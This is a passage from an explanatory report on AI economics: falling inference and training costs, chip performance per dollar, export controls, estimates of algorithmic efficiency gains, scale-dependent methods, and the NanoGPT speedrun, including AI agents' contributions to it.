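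Although a given level of ability gets cheaper each year, the same data show the price of running the best available model rising 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant. On the other two tests, rising prices explained much less of the progress. Higher running costs also make training more expensive, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt many tasks.

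### Running a model on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the small models were a year or less behind on four measures: GPQA, the knowledge test MMLU, Artificial Analysis's combined index, and LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes.

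Quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits, lets much larger models fit on such a card. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, too much for a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits, it takes up about 15 gigabytes. The model also runs faster, because the card has fewer bytes to read for each token. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so software usually divides the parameters into small groups and stores a scaling factor for each group. Rounding still introduces errors, so a test score from the full-precision model may overstate the ability of the compressed one. The largest open models still don't fit on one card. Amazon's Ergo would need at least 18 such cards at 4 bits per parameter.

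Epoch AI concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability, so it would have to keep improving its models or offer better services around them. This is a strong case of the access effect, but the result would be the same if a follower always stayed one year behind. The four measures also mostly test short answers. On long tasks, an agent's stored results take up memory on the card that the weights also need, and a card serving one user gets none of the savings of a busy data centre.

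### Who receives the hardware gains

Buyers get very different amounts of performance for their money. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the second half of 2025, with Nvidia's older H100 as the unit.

| Chip | Designer | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia, for China | 0.32 |
| H100/H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.76 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 |
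| TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 |

On paper, a dollar that Google spends on its own chips buys 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar that another company spends on GB300s. Part of that difference is Nvidia's profit margin, because Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay and Google's and Amazon's at roughly what they pay their manufacturers. A customer who rents a TPU from Google therefore gets less performance per dollar than the table shows. The figures also assume peak speed, which real workloads do not reach. Still, Google avoids Nvidia's margin, which gives it an advantage over any developer that has to buy or rent chips.

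This advantage may spread. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the compute it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, and the two companies have begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers. Open-weight developers can also have the advantage, since Amazon designs Trainium chips and publishes Ergo's weights. Epoch AI uses one typical price per chip but notes that actual prices vary with the customer and the volume, which usually favours the largest buyers.

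Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open models, face a larger disadvantage because of US export controls. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the controls, and in 2025 it provided about a seventh as much computing performance per dollar as a GB300. The gap was smaller for running models because the H20 kept fast memory. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares are based on where the chips are located, and Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad. Some chips also get around the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, far less than the $60 billion that buyers worldwide spent in one quarter.

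Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on the buildings and estimate how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales record to estimate which chips filled the buildings, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that the site has about 113,000 working chips, with the combined performance of 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the upper end of the interval is only about an eighth. Huawei's main chip at Horinger has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about two and a half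 times.

Chinese chip supply is growing, though. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at its own site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye still expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

A follower takes longer to catch up if it pays more for compute than the leader does. At the rate of progress in *Meek Models*, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 20 months behind if both get the same compute per dollar. If the follower got only a third as much compute per dollar, it would be about 30 months behind.

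This handicap applies mainly to training. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, an American hosting company can run the model on the newest Nvidia chips, and its customers get the full benefit of cheaper hardware. Export controls can therefore delay the release of a strong open model without making it expensive to use outside China.

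## Measuring progress in training methods

Training methods don't have prices and published speeds as chips do, so researchers infer from finished models how fast methods are improving. They fix a level of performance, find the least training compute any model used to reach it each year, and fit a rate to the decline. Suppose the least compute used to reach some test score was 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2023, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> in 2024 and 10<sup>23</sup> in 2025. The compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Many studies give a halving time instead. If the compute needed halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2<sup>12/h</sup> a year, so a halving time of eight months means a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year.

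Measuring progress this way requires three facts about each model: its training compute, its performance and its release date. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on several of the estimates, points out that compute is often unknown and that most tests become too easy within a few years. The line for any one score may therefore have only a few points. The alternative is to assume a formula that relates performance to compute and time, and fit it to all the models at once. Any improvement that extra compute does not explain then counts as better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output left over after counting the inputs. But the leftover also includes errors. If someone underestimates a model's training compute, its methods will look better than they were.

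### The early estimates

Hernandez and Brown's best-known estimate is that the compute needed to train a model to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses this as the historical rate. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a 2.5-fold gain each year, with an interval of 1.4-fold to 8-fold.

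The most cited estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold yearly gain that is usually rounded to three. The interval around this estimate was first 4.5 to 14.3 months, but after a data update it widened to between 2 and 22 months in the conference version, equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives two- to sixfold a year, which matches the older, narrower interval.

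A few ideas account for much of the progress. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes almost two years of it to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It attributes another 8 to 16 months to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed developers how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text.

### Estimates since 2025

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale to compare models over many years. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the same approach. Each model m has an ability C<sub>m</sub>, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D<sub>b</sub>. The model's expected score on the benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub> and is 50% when the two are equal. Researchers can therefore compare two models that were never run on the same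 benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

They then related ability to training compute F:

C<sub>m</sub> = k × log(F) + q,

where k is how much ability extra compute buys and q is the quality of the methods. (The logarithm is natural.) To find k, they needed models that differ in size but not in recipe, and they had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

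That figure depends heavily on which Llama generation k comes from. The first generation gives a fivefold gain each year (95% confidence interval: 2 to 10), Llama 2 gives fourfold (1 to 10), and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold (7 to 50). Additional compute seemed to improve ability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so better methods had to account for more of the overall improvement. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best methods rather than those with the highest ability, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

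All of this assumes that a method saves the same factor of compute in small and large runs, which is doubtful. Ho's 2024 estimate also relies on the questionable assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. In 2025, Whitfill and two colleagues again estimated threefold growth a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

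Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption of equal methods. They used the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate separate effects for compute, release period and developer. The release-period effect measures progress shared across the field. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold. The periods' midpoints are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the cut was 11-fold, or about 4.4-fold a year.

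The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper measures ability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and takes its compute figures from Epoch AI. For each of a series of index scores, MIRI found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year. On a weighted average of the lines, with weights that MIRI chose by judgement, it falls about 60-fold.

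Critics objected that the individual lines are too erratic to trust, since their slopes run from twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. The steepest line is for a score first reached by xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less, but training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. Selecting the model that used the least compute also favours errors, because a model will set a false record if its compute is underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of 200-fold a year, before MIRI corrected a few such underestimates.

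Test scores may also overstate the ability of newer models. Their developers are more likely to have tuned them to the tests, and the test questions may have leaked into their training text. Reasoning models also use extra compute every time they answer, which their training compute totals don't include.

MIRI answered one objection by removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that critics considered wasteful. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The median is the better figure because one implausible line can't move it far. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. One of the sharper critics, asked to forecast the same measure for the following year, expected about 13-fold, so the two sides disagreed more about what the number means than about its size.

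Two of Alibaba's open models show how such a rate can arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and beat it on most tests when allowed to reason before answering. A tenfold gain in that time is equivalent to about 40-fold a year. Without the later stages of training, the two models were about equally capable.

Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and estimated a gain of about tenfold a year across all stages of training combined, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He called the evidence shoddy. A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that the rate is at least several-fold. The small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, which took the same amount of compute to train, and this implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

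### Reaching a new ability and matching an old one

Much of the disagreement comes from combining two rates. The frontier rate is the gain that better methods give a developer trying to build the most capable model yet. The catch-up rate is how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a company might calculate its frontier rate. The company trains its best model of 2025 with 10<sup>25</sup> operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, so the new methods reduce the operations needed by a factor of about 3.3. Outsiders can rarely do this calculation, because developers seldom publish the scaling curve it requires.

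A follower can progress faster than the frontier rate because, unlike the leader, it has someone to copy. It knows that the ability is possible and roughly what kind of training produced it, and it may be able to use the leader's model to generate training data.

Estimates of progress from the same MMLU-Pro data can differ widely. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest training run that reached a low score, 15% after correcting for guesses. It shrank 50-fold among ten major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. A model first reached that score in January 2023 and the data end in March 2025, so these are falls of at least 6-fold and 60-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold for shared progress in the same set of models. The larger figures include the advantages of particular developers and models, and they track whichever model used the least compute.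 At the top of the score range, by contrast, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance.

The simple case, in which every developer receives the same gain, is undermined if the catch-up rate exceeds the frontier rate. If the leader's methods improve threefold a year while the compute needed to match its last model falls 16-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could match that model in about 10 months. With the shared threefold gain alone, it would take 25 months. The faster rate narrows the gap, but only while there is a stronger model to follow.

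The frontier rate matters more for a developer that has a fixed amount of compute and no one to copy. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, and that better methods would have provided about 0.3 of those units without any growth in compute. A developer with fixed compute would therefore improve at a little over half the leaders' speed. Fogelson and colleagues estimated almost the same fraction, 55%, for growth in the length of tasks that models can finish.

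### Loss, later training and distilled models

Researchers also get different rates because they measure performance differently. A study that uses pretraining loss counts only improvements in predicting text. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A study using loss would therefore find no progress in OpenAI's methods between the two models, despite a large gain on benchmarks that came mostly from reinforcement learning. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that progress in loss alone had fallen somewhat below threefold a year by 2025, partly because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and to data that improve test scores more than loss.

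Benchmarks capture the gains from post-training, but compute totals usually leave out the compute it used. Developers publish little about how much that is. MIRI thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models before 2025, so the omission should matter little for them. Grok 4 is an exception, and a study that counts only its pretraining compute will overstate the efficiency of its training methods. Ho and Arden Berg separately estimated that the first reasoning models gave a gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. A yearly rate fitted to a period that includes this single jump will be higher than one fitted to the years before it.

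Distilled models raise a similar accounting problem. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT and took about 3% of the compute to train, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to measure the compute needed to produce an ability from scratch. MIRI included them because, in practice, a follower can use whatever models already exist. Each choice suits its question, but outsiders often can't tell whether a developer used distillation.

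Because of these distinctions, an accurate rate can still mislead when it is applied to the wrong question. Distillation should count when a government estimates how soon a small group could match a dangerous model, but not when an investor assesses whether that group could overtake the leader. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of estimates from 3- to 60-fold a year, but the estimates at the two ends largely measure different things.

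### Better data and better models

The term "algorithmic progress" suggests better model designs, but developers can also save compute by training on better text. Ho noticed that a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, from 2019. The two models' designs seem too similar to explain a gain that large.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, experimentally separated the effect of training recipes from the effect of data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a public recipe that used the best-known methods of the time, including the model's design and the procedure for adjusting its weights. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, in runs of several sizes up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

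Loss is not comparable across the models, because each dataset is a different text to predict. The study instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and repeated runs to reduce noise. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, six years of better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better models raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent. Adding a data effect and a model effect, with no interaction between them, explained 88% of the variation in scores, so newer data also helped older models.

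The training data had changed a lot. The 2019 set, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Sets such as Ultra-FineWeb, from 2025, start from scrapes of the whole web and use a trained classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the other estimates, but the experiment left out several things those estimates include. The starting recipe was already a Transformer, the researchers did no reinforcement learning, and they used only public methods and data. The models were also tiny, trained with a millionth of the compute of a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation run.

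The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 probably overstates the importance of data for the largest models, because the models tested were small. Patel and Han caution that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. If a developer filters too strictly, the model has to read the same text dozens of times, which gives worse results. Many improvements in model design also save no compute at small sizes, because they are meant to keep a run stable across thousands of chips or to make a larger model fit in memory.

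The result still matters for open developers, because data and model designs spread differently. A paper on a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, contains nearly everything a reader needs to use it, while a paper on a better dataset does not contain the data. The 12-fold gain came from data that anyone can download, so open developers already have it, but the leading companies also pay for data that nobody else sees. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each have billions of dollars in data-related costs, including simulated tasks for reinforcement learning.

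Nobody outside the closed frontier developers knows how much compute their private data saves. If training on it takes a third as much compute as training on the best public data, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and all the same methods would have only a thirtieth of its effective compute. If efficiency gains available to both triple effective compute each year, the private data would add 12 months to the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The follower could shorten that time by buying similar data or by training on the leader's outputs, which carry some of the private data's value.

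### The argument that methods have improved little

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that anyone has shown a long exponential improvement in training methods. Byrnes argues that three well-known figures that seem to support one another describe different things: Ho's 2024 figure of threefold a year; a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and the roughly threefold algorithmic share in *The Price of Progress*.

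The third is the easiest to separate, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, not of training them. For GPQA Diamond, the 90% confidence interval for the algorithmic share is 1.5- to 6.8-fold a year. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this progress. As the largest models improve, developers can distil them into better small ones, which are cheap to run. The price of a given ability then falls even if training a large model from scratch costs as much as before.

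Byrnes disputes Ho's figure by citing *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which found that the largest efficiency gains come from changes that help big training runs more than small ones. If developers adopt such a change once and then keep adding compute, a fitted trend can show steady progress in methods during years when nobody invented a new one.

Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys many more, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers that to 40%. If engineers get it back to 60%, they could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, even though the company is only as efficient as it was before it bought the chips. Multiplying the improvement by the growth in chips would overstate the total gain. Published figures fit this account, with large training runs achieving about 30% of peak speed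 in 2019, 46% in 2022, and around 40% in 2024 and 2025.

Byrnes sorts progress into five kinds. The first is improvement in the core learning method, which he puts at perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, on top of the Transformer itself. The others are:

- techniques that let models handle long texts, whose value he doesn't know how to quantify
- engineering for particular chips, which saves a lot at first but runs into a ceiling
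- better data, including data that stronger models generate
- changes such as reinforcement learning, which give models new abilities and which he does not count as efficiency

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. This split is a guess, and others would fit the total equally well. But excluding the hardware gain leaves a 100-fold gain over seven years, which is only 1.9-fold a year, the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiment.

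The weakest part of the critique is Byrnes's tenfold limit on gains from learning methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covers methods only up to mid-2023, and one commenter listed more than a dozen later ones that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used. One of these, the Muon optimizer, may alone halve the compute needed for training. Byrnes first put the limit at three- to fivefold and raised it after comments like this one.

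Another commenter disputed the decision to leave out reinforcement learning, arguing that a small model with it can match a much larger model without it, so it saves training compute by the usual definition. The objection is right if the question is how soon open developers can match a closed model, because any saving they can also get helps them, whether it comes from a better algorithm or cleaner data. Byrnes's distinctions matter more for forecasting, since a ceiling on engineering gains or a one-time change in design would make past rates of progress a poor guide to future ones.

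### From a yearly rate to a waiting time

The time that a given gain takes is

months = 12 × log(gain) ÷ log(yearly rate).

A hundredfold gain always takes twice as long as a tenfold one. The table applies the formula to rates near the estimates above.

| Yearly gain | Months to halve compute | Months to a tenfold gain | Months to a hundredfold gain | Estimates near this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
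| 2× | 12 | 40 | 80 | Patel and Han; nanochat without hardware |
| 3× | 8 | 25 | 50 | Ho's 2024 estimate; shared progress in Mertens and colleagues |
| 5× | 5 | 17 | 34 | Ho and colleagues, using the first two Llama generations |
| 10× | 4 | 12 | 24 | Ho's 2026 best guess for all training |
| 16× | 3 | 10 | 20 | MIRI, median |
| 60× | 2 | 7 | 14 | MIRI, weighted average |

A reasonable working range for a leader's own progress is three- to fivefold a year. For a follower that can learn from existing models, 5- to 16-fold is more plausible, and there is little evidence for anything faster. At 60-fold a year, matching a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation model that costs $22 million to train would cost about $6,000 two years later. Costs have fallen that fast for low scores, which very small models can now reach, but a few erratic trend lines are not enough evidence to expect the same for the strongest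 models.

The table measures compute, so it leaves out the effect of cheaper chips. If chips provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, a threefold annual gain from better training methods becomes a 4.5-fold annual fall in cost, and the wait for a tenfold fall drops from 25 months to about 18. If methods improve 16-fold a year, cheaper chips shorten the wait by only about a month.

The rates may also be out of date, since they all come from models and methods from 2025 or earlier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. The fall in loss alone does not show how much came from better methods and how much from more compute, so it is not yet clear which row of the table describes 2026.

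## Whether gains grow with the size of the training run

Describing efficiency gains with a single yearly rate, such as threefold or tenfold, assumes that a better method helps every developer equally. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss falls along a straight line as training compute grows. Some new methods shift that line sideways, which cuts the compute needed by the same factor, say three, in runs of every size. Others make the line steeper, so they save little compute in small runs and a great deal in large ones.

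Suppose an old training method and a new one both reach a loss 4 above the lowest achievable loss after 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Each halving of that gap takes 10,000 times as much compute with the old method, but 1,000 times as much with the new one.

| Loss above the floor | Operations, old method | Operations, new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | none |
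| 2 | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10-fold |
| 1 | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> | 100-fold |
| 0.5 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,000-fold |

The same invention would give a tenfold efficiency gain to a university group training with 10<sup>18</sup> operations and a hundredfold gain to a company training with 10<sup>21</sup>. Counted in operations of the old method, the company's compute would grow from 1,000 times the university's to 10,000 times.

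### Experiments on a decade of methods

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests whether real methods behave like this. Hans Gundlach, who also led *Meek Models*, and six colleagues wanted to explain Ho's 2024 estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers first ran ablations, in which they removed one improvement from a model, retrained it and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements they tested, such as better optimizers and better ways of encoding word order, each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the change in basic design, would make a modern small model 21.7 times as efficient as its predecessor from before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

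Three other improvements were hard to test this way, so the team took rough figures from other studies: threefold for better datasets, 1.6-fold for better tokenizers (which split text into fragments) and twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Combined with the improvements the team tested, these gave a total of about 76-fold, still a factor of 290 short of 22,000.

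The team then tested whether differences in the scaling slopes could explain the missing factor. They trained three designs at many sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four later refinements, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer made the slope much steeper, while the refinements barely changed it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

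If the old exponent is a and the new one is b, the saving grows in proportion to C<sup>b/a − 1</sup>, where C is the compute used with the new method. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4.

The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text also saves more in larger runs. The earlier rule, from Kaplan's 2020 scaling laws, put too much of any extra compute into bigger models, so it wasted more compute as runs grew. The team calculated this effect instead of testing it.

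The team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the training compute it gives for a notable model in 2023. At that size, replacing LSTMs with transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these factors multiply, the team uses their logarithms to measure each change's share of the gain. Transformers account for 72%, and transformers and the Chinchilla rule, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale, together account for 88%. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the gain over the same years may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give in a decade.

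The total of 3,360 is uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so estimating the gain at 2023 budgets requires extrapolating over a factor of tens of thousands in compute. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations unchanged, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also put far more work into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and better tuning might reduce the LSTM's disadvantage. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes provide most of the gain is more robust, because it holds for every total in that range.

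The study may even understate how much of the gain depends on scale, because it treats mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger savings, 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> operations in one and 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup> in the other. In both papers, the saving grew with compute.

### Sorting methods by how much compute they need

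*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into two groups. Compute-independent methods reduce the compute needed by a similar factor at any scale. Compute-dependent methods help little or even do harm in small runs, and become valuable only in large ones.

They first estimated each method's saving from published results. They then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and changed one method at a time. A factor of 2 means the changed model reached the same loss in half as many training steps as the unchanged one, and a factor below 1 means it needed more steps.

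| Method | Group | From published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
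| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. Sparse attention reduces computation by relating each token to only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention saves memory, which helps mainly when a trained model generates text. FlashAttention performs the same operations faster, so it hardly changes the factor, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

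As predicted, the compute-dependent methods did less harm in the larger model. But the combined saving from the methods that should have been independent of scale fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, these methods would soon save nothing, yet developers still use rotary encoding and forms of normalization in much larger models. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially when the larger model is about one ten-thousandth the size of Amazon's Ergo.

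Some of the reported numbers also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the unchanged model. By the study's own definition, their factors should be at least 1, but they are reported as 0.96 and 0.93. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the two groups, and the evidence for large compute-dependent gains comes mostly from the published results. The transformer's figure, for example, comes from translation models in the paper that introduced the design.

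### What small budgets can discover

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed collection of web text, and their model must reach a loss of 3.28 on text it has not seen. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. His training run took 45 minutes on the same number of chips, which would cost $12 at $2 per chip-hour.

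Entrants had cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The record hardly moved until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. In May 2026, three students in a Yale class cut it to 81.2 seconds after dozens of failed experiments, as one of them recounts in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). The largest recent cut came in October, when Brunborg (2026) reported in *N-gram hinted language modeling* that giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams (short sequences of tokens) reduced the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The 6.7-second run costs about three cents at the same chip price.

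METR classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by 1.6. At first, entrants were mostly catching up with published research, and only one of the first 20 records used a new idea, compared with a third of the records since. METR also judged how hard each idea was to find. Shallow and moderate ideas sped up training by a factor of about 21, and deeper ones by about 1.5.

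Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate, but many recent human records were similar. By August, five records credited an AI agent. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR concluded that these records had provided a fairly small share of the progress and that it was hard to tell whether the contest had sped up.

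A single run is cheap, but searching for a better one may be expensive. The AI company Prime Intellect had two agents work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and mainly allows changes to the optimizer. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. The agents' roughly 10,000 trial runs used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost about $28,000 even at $2 an hour.

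People later moved well ahead again. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on this version of the contest. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps and closed 82% of the gap to the new human record. Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed 52%.

### Whether these discoveries work in large runs

Some gains from the contest clearly carry over to larger models. An entrant invented the Muon optimizer for the third record, and developers later used it to train the large open-weight models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. When Gundlach analyzed the contest, he found similar savings in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, although they were slightly larger in the small model. He also found that nearly all of the fall in training time came from using fewer operations, while faster software contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

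Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this small scale has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, well below the usual threefold estimate. This gap is what we would expect if the largest efficiency gains require large training runs. But the contest also fixes the training data, so its results exclude any gains from better text.

Other tricks work only at one size. Entrants can tune their settings to this exact model and target, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. Brunborg's hints may be among them, because a large model has already learned many common sequences and probably benefits less from reminders. Karpathy's nanochat contest accepts only changes that work at several model sizes, to exclude such tricks. A method can even become harmful as runs grow. Forethought cites a paper which found that with enough compute, it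 is best not to filter training text.

Entrants in the contest are also likely to miss methods that help only at large scale. An entrant who tried sparse attention on a model this small might find that it slowed training and drop it, even if it would have saved a large developer millions of dollars.

### Which developers benefit

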